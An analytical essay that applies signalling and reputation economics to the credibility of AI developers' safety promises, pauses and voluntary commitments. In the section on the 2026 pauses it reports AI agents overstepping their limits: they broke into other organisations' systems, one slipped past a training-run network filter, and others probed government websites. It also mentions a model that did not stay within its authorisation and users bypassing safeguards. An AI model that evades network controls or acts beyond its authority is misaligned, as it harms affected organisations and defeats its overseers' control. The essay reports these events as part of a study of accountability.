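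Rosenstock also warns that a signal loses its meaning once people reward it and developers can earn the reward without the conduct it is meant to show. If investors or officials began to favour companies that pause, a careless developer could pause training during a week of planned maintenance, or announce that it was "holding back" a model that was not ready. In the calculation above, a rising benefit drew in the careless developers in the same way.

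Her work with Cailin O'Connor on apologies helps in judging what companies do after an accident. In their model, a player who has failed to cooperate can apologise to show that they intend to cooperate in future. Cooperation can survive if apologies are either costly or hard to fake, as long as the same players meet often enough and some will risk accepting an apology.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in the summer of 2026, after their models broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for the behaviour its makers want) that prepares its latest models for release (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had also kept its largest planned run of this kind on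 hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an AI agent in a training run had slipped past a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. A few days later, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests,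 the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI's summer pause is over. Anthropic's account suggests that its training pause lasted only weeks, though it is less clear whether the external evaluations have resumed. OpenAI said it would end the September pause only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it had apparently not announced a restart by 7 October. This pause is an installment cost, but OpenAI judges its own confidence and so can stop incurring the cost whenever it likes.

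Outsiders can't easily tell how much any of this cost OpenAI. The company began rolling out its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run, so the summer pause did not keep a new product off the market for long. The September pause is broader and has no fixed end, which probably makes it more expensive. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra gives up sales of a new model, but OpenAI still has GPT-6 Astra to sell. Releasing a model that exceeds its authority could also have cost OpenAI a good deal in lawsuits and lost customers. The relevant cost is what remains after subtracting these avoided losses, and it may be small.

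Outsiders could confirm very little. Customers can't see whether a training run has been paused, and the company can use the idle chips for other work. A missing release is easier to check, because anyone can see in November whether GPT-6.1 Astra came out in October. But if it didn't, outsiders won't know whether OpenAI held it back because it was unsafe, late or disappointing.

The timing weakens these signals further. Once a company's models have broken into someone else's systems, another break-in would bring investigations and angry customers, which even a developer that cares nothing for safety wants to avoid. The incident therefore lowers the cost of a pause for a careless developer, perhaps from 80 to 40, which is the case in which the signal fails. Suppose 95% of careful developers and 70% of careless ones pause after an incident. A pause then raises a 60% belief that a developer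 is careful to only 67%. A failure to pause lowers it to 20%, so failing to pause is more informative than pausing.

The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic published a 244-page system card in April for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security weaknesses. Anthropic gave selected technology partners access so that they could strengthen their defences first. It held the model back more than three months before it disclosed its models' break-ins, and outsiders could see that the model was not on general sale. If 40% of careful developers would hold back such a model without an incident to force them, and only 5% of careless ones would, the likelihood ratio is 8, and a 60% belief that the developer is careful rises to 92%. Those shares are invented, and the 5% could be much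 too low if holding back a model is good publicity.

### When restraint is good for business

Critics of Anthropic think its safety measures serve its commercial interests. An analysis from Fudan University describes the company's limits on military use, its cybersecurity work and its policy advocacy as parts of a safety narrative that strengthens its market position. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, refers to a "veneer of safety" that the company had used to market itself. A developer may also hope that its voluntary restraint will become a legal duty for all developers, which would hurt rivals that had not prepared.

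Restraint can be informative even when the developer profits from it. The separating condition requires the careful developer to gain on balance, just as Spence's able workers earn more than their education costs them. Restraint can also be both profitable and justified. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, a commentator who had found Anthropic's newer Fable model exceptionally capable accepted that the company's cautious roll-out was warranted, but noted that users had apparently bypassed the model's safeguards soon after its public release.

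The objection succeeds when a careless developer could have made the same profit. Any developer, careful or careless, can advertise a model's power by announcing that it is too dangerous to sell. If the publicity is worth 45, the careless developer's cost of holding the model back falls from 80 to 35. That is less than the 50 it gains from being believed, so it holds its model back too. To judge how much an act of restraint proves, an outsider should therefore estimate what the publicity was worth and ask whether a rival with weaker safeguards could have gained it too. The objection is weaker when a developer holds back quietly and outsiders learn about it from someone else.

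Even a convincing act is evidence mainly about the conditions at the time the developer performed it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes two reasons why costly signals between governments may stop reassuring, and both apply to companies. The sender may become so powerful that the old costs are trivial compared with what it could gain, and its intentions may change even if the same people stay in charge. A penalty of 80 will deter a developer from breaking a promise when it would gain 50, but not when it would gain 500. If the value of being first keeps rising, a promise that was safe to rely on in 2026 may need a larger penalty to remain reliable a year later.

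## How reputation and repeated dealings keep a promise

A developer may keep a burdensome promise because it wants the other side to go on dealing with it. Without going to court, customers can stop buying, researchers can turn down its job offers, and officials can stop giving it the benefit of the doubt. This works only if they find out that the developer broke its word, and if their reaction hurts the developer more than breaking the promise helped it.

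### When a promise enforces itself

Suppose a developer promises a customer to test every model for dangerous capabilities before release. If the developer skips the tests, it gains *g* once, but with probability *q* the customer finds out and withdraws its cooperation, which is worth *s* to the developer in every period. The developer values a payment one period away at δ (delta) times the same payment today, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1.

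A customer who finds out stops cooperating from the next period onwards. The developer then loses *s* next period, which is worth δ*s* today, another *s* the period after, which is worth δ²*s*, and so on without end. These losses add up to δ*s*/(1 − δ). They occur only with probability *q*, so the developer does at least as well by keeping its promise if

*g* ≤ *q*δ*s*/(1 − δ)

A promise that meets this condition enforces itself. If *s* is 10, it can withstand the following temptations:

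| Discount factor (δ) | Probability of discovery (*q*) | Largest temptation the promise withstands |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100% | 190 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 40 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 19 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 4 |

A developer that would gain 50 by skipping the tests keeps its promise only in the top row.

Reputation gives a developer less reason to be honest when its claims are hard to check, even though people often rely on reputation in those cases. If outsiders have trouble checking whether the tests took place, the chance that they discover a false assurance (*q*) is low, and the deterrent shrinks in proportion. If a customer will never find out, the developer has no reputational reason to be honest with them, however much business is at stake.

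The same condition applies to a promise about a continuing practice, such as "we monitor our models". Here *g* is what the developer saves in each period by not monitoring, and *q* is the chance of discovery in each period. A developer that cheats and is not discovered faces the same choice in the next period, so if cheating is worthwhile once, it remains worthwhile in later periods.

In the table, the customer has only one chance to discover a broken promise, right after the breach. But emails and test logs can surface much later, as OpenAI's internal emails did after the Hugging Face attack. If the customer has a chance *h* of discovering the breach in every later period, *q*δ in the condition becomes *h*δ/(1 − δ + *h*δ). With *h* at 10% and δ at 0.95, the developer keeps the promise despite a temptation of up to about 131, instead of 19. So a customer who can't inspect the test logs today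 may still gain something by insisting that the developer keep them.

The calculation also assumes that the customer would leave. A bank that has built its customer service on a model may lose more by switching than by putting up with a broken promise. If the developer knows this, only the business that the bank would take elsewhere counts towards *s*.

### Agreements that no court enforces

Businesses relied on relational contracts long before economists modelled them. Macaulay (1963), in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, reported that Wisconsin companies often settled disputes without mentioning the contract or threatening to sue, partly because they wanted to do business with each other again. The economist Jonathan Levin showed in 2003 that the discounted value of two sides' gains from continuing to work together limits the rewards they can credibly promise each other this way.

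A relational contract can also depend on unprovable facts, such as a safety team's lack of power. *q* is close to 1 for an evaluator who works inside the developer and can leave if the team lacks power, but 0 for a customer who never hears about the team. The developer may therefore have a working relational contract with the evaluator but not with the customer, even though it has given both the same assurance.

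Whether a developer keeps its word can also depend on who employs the evaluator. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) showed in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* that the temptation to break an understanding depends on whether the two parties belong to the same firm. Suppose a developer promises not to release a model without its testers' approval. The developer already owns the equipment and results of testers it employs, whereas testers at an outside laboratory can take their skills and equipment to a rival. The developer therefore gains and loses different things by breaking its word in each case, and may have enough reason to keep the promise in one but not the other.

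Customers can strengthen a promise by paying more. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, found that a firm keeps its word only if its price is far enough above the costs it could recover by stopping production. The profit it would lose on future sales must exceed what it gains by cheating. Suppose a careful service costs a developer 8 per period and skimping on safety would save 3. If the discount factor is 0.8 and skimping is certain to be discovered, the developer stays careful at any price of at least 8.75, because a profit of 0.75 in every future period is worth 3 today. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the price must be at least 15.5.

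The developer therefore stands to lose future profit rather than revenue. A developer in a price war may have enormous sales but very little profit, so it loses little when a customer leaves unless it expects to raise its prices later. Klein and Leffler also concluded that advertising is a favourable sign. A firm can't recover what it spent on a brand, so it has more to lose if customers leave.

Outsiders often don't know how much a developer values their cooperation. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) studies a similar problem, in which a principal promises to pay an agent for work and only the principal knows how well she would do if the relationship ended. If she has the bargaining power, she wants to exaggerate how much she needs the agent, so that the agent trusts her promises and works hard. She then wants to break those promises. A developer that tells a regulator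 "we would be nothing without public trust" could be exaggerating for a similar reason. The regulator can learn more by working out how losing that trust would affect the developer's sales.

### Why a careless developer may behave well for years

The condition above assumes that neither side knows which period will be the last. If both know, the developer has nothing to lose by breaking its word in that period. Both sides foresee this, so keeping its word in the period before brings the developer no future benefit either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. The economist Reinhard Selten illustrated this with a chain store that faces one possible competitor after another in a fixed number of towns. The store would like to deter later competitors by starting a price war with the first, but by this reasoning it never fights.

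Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, changed the result of Selten's game by adding a small doubt about the players' payoffs. If competitors think there is even a slight chance that the store prefers to fight, a store that would rather not fight still gains by fighting early, because competitors remain unsure which kind of store they face. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, concluded that such a fight can be rational even if the store loses money on it, because the reputation keeps later competitors away. So reputation does not always work in the public's favour. For example, a developer might withdraw its product at a loss from the first country to regulate it strictly, to discourage other countries from doing the same.

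Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, worked through a five-period example about a board choosing between two candidates for a post. With a customer as the board and two suppliers as the candidates, it runs as follows:

- In each period, the customer hires either an ordinary supplier, which is worth 0.5 to it, or a developer. The developer is worth 1 if it acts carefully and 0 if it acts carelessly.
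- A careful developer always acts carefully. A careless one earns 3 in a period if the customer hires it and it acts carelessly, and 2 if the customer hires it and it acts carefully. Without the contract, it earns 1 by acting carelessly and nothing by acting carefully.
- The customer sees afterwards how the developer acted, and at the start gives it a one-in-three chance of being careful.

In a single period, the customer would choose the ordinary supplier, since one third is less than 0.5. Over five periods, both sides can do better:

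| Period | Customer's belief that the developer is careful | Customer's choice | What a careless developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 33% | Hires the developer | Acts carefully |
| 4 | 33% | Hires the developer | Acts carefully half the time |
| 5, after careful conduct in period 4 | 50% | Hires the developer half the time | Acts carelessly |
| 5, after careless conduct in period 4 | 0% | Hires the ordinary supplier | Acts carelessly |

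The careless developer expects to earn 10 in all, compared with 7 if it had acted carelessly from the start. The customer also gains, getting 1 instead of 0.5 in each of the first three periods.

The customer's belief does not change during those three periods, because both types behave perfectly and the likelihood ratio of a perfect record is therefore 1. The customer is right to expect careful conduct in period 2 but would be wrong to conclude that the developer is careful. A developer's record may be good evidence of what it will do next month but poor evidence of what it will do once good behaviour is no longer in its interest.

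The longer dealings last, the less initial trust the customer needs. The minimum trust that justifies hiring the developer halves with each extra period remaining, so with ten periods left, anything above about 0.1% is enough. Salonen and Wiberg suggest that a sufficiently well-paid post may keep a revolutionary quiet for a very long time without changing his ideology. A profitable market could similarly lead a careless developer to keep its promises without changing its priorities.

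### Trust earned at low stakes and spent at high stakes

The periods in that example all matter equally, but in real life some decisions matter far more than others, and an untrustworthy speaker can wait for an important one. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, examined how a listener should treat an adviser who may be a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The listener can learn about the adviser only from what the adviser does, so an enemy gives accurate and valuable advice while the stakes are small and lies when they are large.

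An example with invented numbers makes the enemy's calculation clear. Let the stakes in four successive periods be 1, 2, 4 and 20. If the listener follows true advice, the listener gains the stake and the enemy loses the same amount. If the listener follows a lie, the enemy gains it and the listener loses it. The listener then discovers the lie and ignores the adviser from that point on. The enemy can lie only once, so it must choose when:

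| Period of the lie | Lost earlier by telling the truth | Gained by the lie | Enemy's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 20 | 13 |

The enemy helps the listener three times and then lies. Suppose the listener knows an enemy would do this and is 80% sure that the adviser is a friend. Following the advice throughout still makes sense. The listener gains 7 over the first three periods from either kind of adviser, and expects to gain 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 20, or 12, in the last. Sobel therefore presents his theory both as a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts and as an account of when someone benefits from exploiting a good reputation.

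The danger is reading too much into the first three periods. A listener who assumes that an enemy would have lied half the time doubles the odds after each true statement, from 4 to 32 over the three periods. This raises the belief that the adviser is a friend from 80% to 97%, when it should still be 80%. Suppose that in period 4 the listener would lose 200 by following a lie and still gain 20 by following the truth. Following the advice looks worth about 13 on average if the listener uses 97%, but the expected result is a loss of 24 at the correct 80%.

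A promise to pause development is especially open to this problem. A developer can honour "we will pause if a model proves dangerous" for years without giving anything up, because none of its models has been dangerous enough, and a careless developer would have the same record. Years of accurate statements about prices, uptime or minor bugs don't help much either, because the developer would have gained little by lying about them.

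The listener can guard against this by limiting how much depends on any one piece of advice. If the listener never risks more than 5 in the last period of the example, an enemy who waits until then ends up 2 worse off than if it had never spoken. The enemy does better to lie in one of the first three periods, when the listener loses at most 4 and learns that it is dealing with an enemy. A hospital could do the same by expanding its use of a model in small steps. This works only if the hospital controls the size of the steps and a lie comes to light before the next one. A sudden jump in a model's capabilities could raise the stakes before anyone has tested the developer's honesty at the level below.

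A developer may break a promise it used to keep without any change in its motives. In the self-enforcement condition, a more important decision raises *g*, the gain from breaking the promise, while the value of future cooperation may stay the same. This can happen even though most developers are not enemies of their customers or regulators, and a disaster would hurt them too.

### Why good names fade

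In Sobel's model, the listener learns the truth after each decision. But many of AI developers' claims could be wrong for innocent reasons, such as a forecast of what a model will be unable to do. Benabou and Laroque's *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* extends Sobel's model to insiders and financial gurus whose announcements move prices and whose own information is unreliable. Because honest speakers are sometimes mistaken too, an opportunist can mislead the public repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

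Suppose 10% of a careful developer's safety claims are wrong, compared with 40% of a careless developer's. A wrong claim then has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.40, or 0.25, and lowers an 80% belief that the developer is careful to 50%. A correct claim has a ratio of 0.90 / 0.60, or 1.5, so four correct claims raise the belief back to about 84%. A careless developer can therefore mislead people occasionally and rebuild its reputation in between.

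The same figures show why a very good reputation can make a developer complacent. One wrong claim lowers a belief of 99% only to 96%, so the best-regarded developer loses least from a slip. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proves that, under imperfect monitoring, a player cannot permanently keep a reputation for conduct it would have no reason to continue if everyone knew its type. Once observers are almost convinced, the player loses little by cheating slightly. If it does cheat, its results gradually become worse than those of a player who really is committed, and observers eventually notice. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), by the same economists, covers the case where the player can't see what others think of it.

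These results concern the very long run. They don't show how soon a particular developer's reputation will fade, and it could outlast the company. They are still a reason to keep checking a developer after it has earned a good name, since that is when each lapse harms it least. New leaders can also restart the process, because observers no longer know what type of developer they face.

### How well the conditions fit AI developers

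Developers may one day be able to do without other people's trust. A developer with a decisive lead, meaning one so large that it no longer needs anyone's cooperation, would have little to fear from angry customers or regulators. The prospect weakens promises well before it happens, because it lowers the value of future dealings. Bankruptcy, or a rival's decisive lead, would have the same effect. With *s* at 10 and a discount factor of 0.95 before allowing for such an event, a promise withstands the following temptations:

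| Chance in each period that future cooperation stops mattering | Effective discount factor | Largest temptation, certain discovery | Largest temptation, 10% chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 190 | 19 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 93 | 9.3 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 59 | 5.9 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 32 | 3.2 |

Even a 5% chance per period halves the deterrent. A developer that believes a decisive lead is within reach also finds skipping a month of tests more attractive, so *g* rises as the other side of the condition falls. A developer that tells investors it may soon get far ahead of everyone else gives its other counterparties a reason to rely less on its promises.

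The same table applies to executives. A chief executive who has a 20% chance of leaving each year, and no interest in the company afterwards, has an effective discount factor of 0.76. Shares that she can't sell for several years after leaving would give her a reason to care about the company's later years. A successor may also run the company differently, which makes its past record weaker evidence of how it will behave. If outsiders were 90% sure that the company was careful, and there is an even chance that a new chief executive will change it enough to lower that figure to 60%, they should now be 75% sure.

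A stock-market listing is likely to strengthen promises that outsiders can eventually check and to weaken those they can't. When news of a broken promise gets out, investors immediately cut the share price by roughly what they expect the company to lose over many years, so an executive who plans to sell shares next month feels the whole loss. A hidden breach that improves this quarter's results raises the share price instead.

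Frequent model releases can weaken or strengthen a developer's incentive to keep its promises. If a developer replaces each model after a few months and evidence that it skipped promised tests takes a year to emerge, customers may dismiss the breach because they no longer use that model. But the developer will soon have another model to sell, and customers who blame the company rather than the old model can punish it at the next release. Each release also gives outsiders another chance to compare what the developer said with how the model behaves.

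Several groups can withdraw their cooperation, and the developer stands to lose all of it. If each group has its own *q* and *s*, the condition becomes

*g* ≤ (*q*₁*s*₁ + *q*₂*s*₂ + …) × δ/(1 − δ)

Business customers may give a developer a strong reason to keep a promise, particularly if they have a second supplier and can leave cheaply. Officials who trust a developer may regulate it more lightly later. Employees may matter more than the money at stake suggests, because they see so much of what the developer does. Suppose the cooperation of staff and recruits is worth 3 per period and that of customers 7, but staff have an 80% chance of discovering a broken promise and customers only 10%. With a discount factor of 0.95, the developer does better by keeping the promise unless breaking it would gain more than about 59. Staff account for 46 of that and customers for 13.

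This depends on staff caring about the promise and being willing to leave over it. Some will disagree with the promise, and others will stay for the pay or because they think they can do more good inside. A developer has a strong reason to keep its safety promises if it depends on a few researchers who joined because of them. That reason weakens if the developer can easily replace those researchers, or if AI systems take over much of their work.

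## Which earlier assurances AI developers kept, weakened or broke

If a developer keeps its word only while breaking it would do the developer more harm than good, it should tend to keep promises that are easy to keep or easy to check, and drop those that become burdensome. The record since 2023 allows a rough test of this, with much of the evidence concerning voluntary commitments companies made to the Biden White House.

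### What 16 companies could show for their 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024.

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the commitments. One indicator was whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the phrase required. The researchers ignored leaks and news reports. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team then settled the rest.

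OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The average was 53%, or 52% in the published abstract by Wang and colleagues. Scores varied widely from one commitment to another:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
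| Share safety information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Have people attack the models to find weaknesses | 35% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |

(The last figure is 23% in some passages, because the researchers' tables give Palantir full marks for protecting its weights while their text gives it none.)

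The scores measure how far companies demonstrated that they had kept their commitments, which may be quite different from how far they kept them. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of what they did. A company could guard its weights well and have good security reasons for not disclosing how, so a zero does not mean that it broke its word.

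A company's silence is stronger evidence of a broken promise when the company promised to report publicly, so the 64% score for public reporting is the table's closest measure of whether companies kept their promises. Even OpenAI missed two of the seven points in that category, those for describing its model's limitations and suitable uses.

Some scores are also too generous. A company that made no audio or image models got full credit for marking their output, though the eight companies that did make them averaged 84%. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. A company that had tested its models for years got the same credit as one that started testing because of its promise.

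The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%.

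All 16 companies had signed essentially the same commitments, so nobody could have predicted from the wording which companies would later have evidence of keeping them. Signing early was a somewhat better predictor, but an unreliable one, since Inflection signed in July and scored only 37%. The study did not cover companies that never signed, so it can't show whether signing changed what companies did.

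### What expert reviewers found in 2026

Wang and colleagues recorded whether a company could point to a safety practice, but mostly did not assess the practice's quality. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks experts to judge quality twice a year. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven researchers and policy specialists graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents and news reports up to 3 June 2026, and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators within each area, and the institute averaged the grades.

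Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed.

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier promises to pause if their models came close to danger thresholds. According to one reviewer, OpenAI's revised safety framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do, Google DeepMind has in effect dropped its framework's earlier pause commitments, and Meta has also backslid. Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies also reversed their bans on military use of their models.

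The index also lets readers check a promise made at Seoul in 2024, when seven of the nine companies undertook to publish a safety framework: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai (then called Zhipu). Five had done so by June 2026. The promise was easy to keep and anyone could check it, but according to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral and Z.ai still had not published a framework.

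Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute behind the index has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index's method penalises companies like itself, which publish their model weights so that customers can add whatever safeguards they need. The institute admits that it can't verify what companies say about themselves and often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice.

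The reviewers' outlook affects some findings more than others. They gave six of the nine companies an F for their preparations against AI that could escape human control, and a panel less worried about that danger might have given higher grades. Their outlook matters much less when the finding is that a developer removed a promise from a published document, because anyone can compare the two versions.

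### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required a higher level for more dangerous models. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic highlighted its commitment to pause scaling up its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for the next level.

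In May 2025, Anthropic still promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also describes the original policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

Anthropic replaced this with a set of narrower promises on 24 February 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), what it will do depends on its competitors. The promises concern "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress:

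| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | To delay until it at least matches them |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
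| A competitor is close behind or ahead, and its safety measures are weak | No promise to delay |

The first three rows summarise the policy, and the fourth follows from what the policy leaves out. Outsiders might most want an assurance in that fourth situation, because a developer with a careless rival close behind has the strongest reason to cut corners. Anthropic warns that even in the other three, it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

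The company still promises some things whatever its rivals do, but many of these promises are about what it will publish. It has promised to release a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to have outside experts review some of these reports. It has also promised to set itself safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and to grade its own progress towards them.

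Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change:

- The tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, for example, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, so the government help it had hoped for had not arrived.
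- The safeguards for more advanced models might be impossible for one company to build alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest safeguards would then set the pace. It could have kept the old promise in name by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the promise's intent. In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, it attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

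According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and some now consider all such promises from AI developers worthless. One Future of Life Institute reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

It is more accurate to say that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause than that it broke it. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while careless rivals went ahead, had not yet arisen. By its own account, it dropped the promise before keeping it would have meant falling behind. The difference may not matter much to an employee who joined because of the promise, or to an official who counted on it. Both relied on Anthropic's word that it would stop at a dangerous moment in the future, and they have lost that assurance even if Anthropic is right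 that pausing alone would do more harm than good.

Two smaller changes had also each relieved Anthropic of a duty at about the time it would have had to carry it out, though its explanations for both are plausible. When Anthropic announced the policy in 2023, it promised to write its ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the evaluations for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, saying that the commitment added unnecessary complexity. Two months later, it activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. Anthropic (2026) records that in the same month it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect its weights against sophisticated insiders. It explained that criminals were more likely to get round a model's safeguards than to steal the model.

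Anthropic (2023) wrote in the first version of the policy that it would "evolve over time", so nobody had reason to think it was fixed. Under the current version, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes and the board approves them. The company may publish a change as late as the day it takes effect, so people relying on a promise may get no warning. "We will pause" therefore means "we will pause unless we announce that we have changed our minds". Such a promise still has some value, because Anthropic had to withdraw its promise in public and explain itself, and it received a good deal of criticism.

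Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026, nine months after withdrawing the promise. It also delayed early training of its next model from November to January. It planned to use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up computing systems that better protect its models' weights. In future, it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones. Amodei wrote that no particular safety problem had prompted the six-week delay.

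So a developer may pause without having promised to, and one that drops a promise may still do what it had promised. It is unclear how much the pause cost Anthropic. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, jumped on the news. The prospect of a higher share price would give even a careless developer a reason to pause.

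### Three assurances that people still argue about

Some of the best-known disputes concern a single sentence in an announcement, or a private conversation. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on "superalignment", meaning ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It said it was dedicating 20% of the computing power it had already secured to this work over the next four years. The announcement also invited researchers to apply for jobs, so the people most likely to rely on the pledge were those deciding where to work.

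Ten months later both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that his researchers had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported soon afterwards, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20%.

OpenAI's 20% promise did not specify how much the team would get each year or who would keep count. OpenAI could argue that it had until 2027 to use the full amount, or that safety work by other teams should count. These arguments are hard to reconcile with OpenAI disbanding the team so soon, but outsiders can't determine whether it kept the promise without its figures. A researcher who wanted to rely on the promise could have asked before joining how much of the 20% the team would have by the end of the first year.

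In 2023 Google promised to publish safety reports on significant new models when it released them to the public. Whether it kept that promise depends on what counts as a release. On 25 March 2025 it let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, but it published the model card (a summary of a model's testing and limitations) about three weeks later. That August, dozens of British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its commitments. Google had labelled the March version experimental, and it maintained that it had kept its commitments.

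Whatever the label meant, users had no safety report during those weeks. But Google did eventually publish one, and its record until then was good, with a score of 86% for public reporting in the 2025 study of the White House commitments. Google seems to have kept its promise late and with little detail, rather than abandoned it. Critics noticed the missing report within days because anyone could check whether it had been published.

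The third dispute is about whether Anthropic made a promise at all. In 2023 the company wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Some people in AI safety understood that it had gone further in private and said it would not advance the frontier. They felt misled in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and claimed that it outperformed the best rival models. Others said the company had never made such a commitment.

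A hope is weaker than a promise, but people recalling a private conversation may confuse the two. Anthropic's later position is at least clear. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company can raise safety standards across the industry more effectively if it leads, while admitting that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Anyone who gave money or took a job because they expected Anthropic to stay behind the frontier was relying on something they could not quote back to the company. They would have been wise to ask for it in writing, and even a refusal would have been informative.

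### Promises that developers kept

Developers have kept many promises, though these attract less attention than broken ones. All 16 companies in the White House study published something about what their models could do. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI could each show that they rewarded outsiders for reporting weaknesses, including weaknesses in their AI systems. Outsiders found this evidence, but the companies had written it.

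For most other kept promises, the main evidence is the company's own account. Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards once a model might help someone with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons, and the company activated them in May 2025. Among other things, it built classifiers, programs that scan users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic says it used the safeguards even where it was unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold, and that the cost was reasonable.

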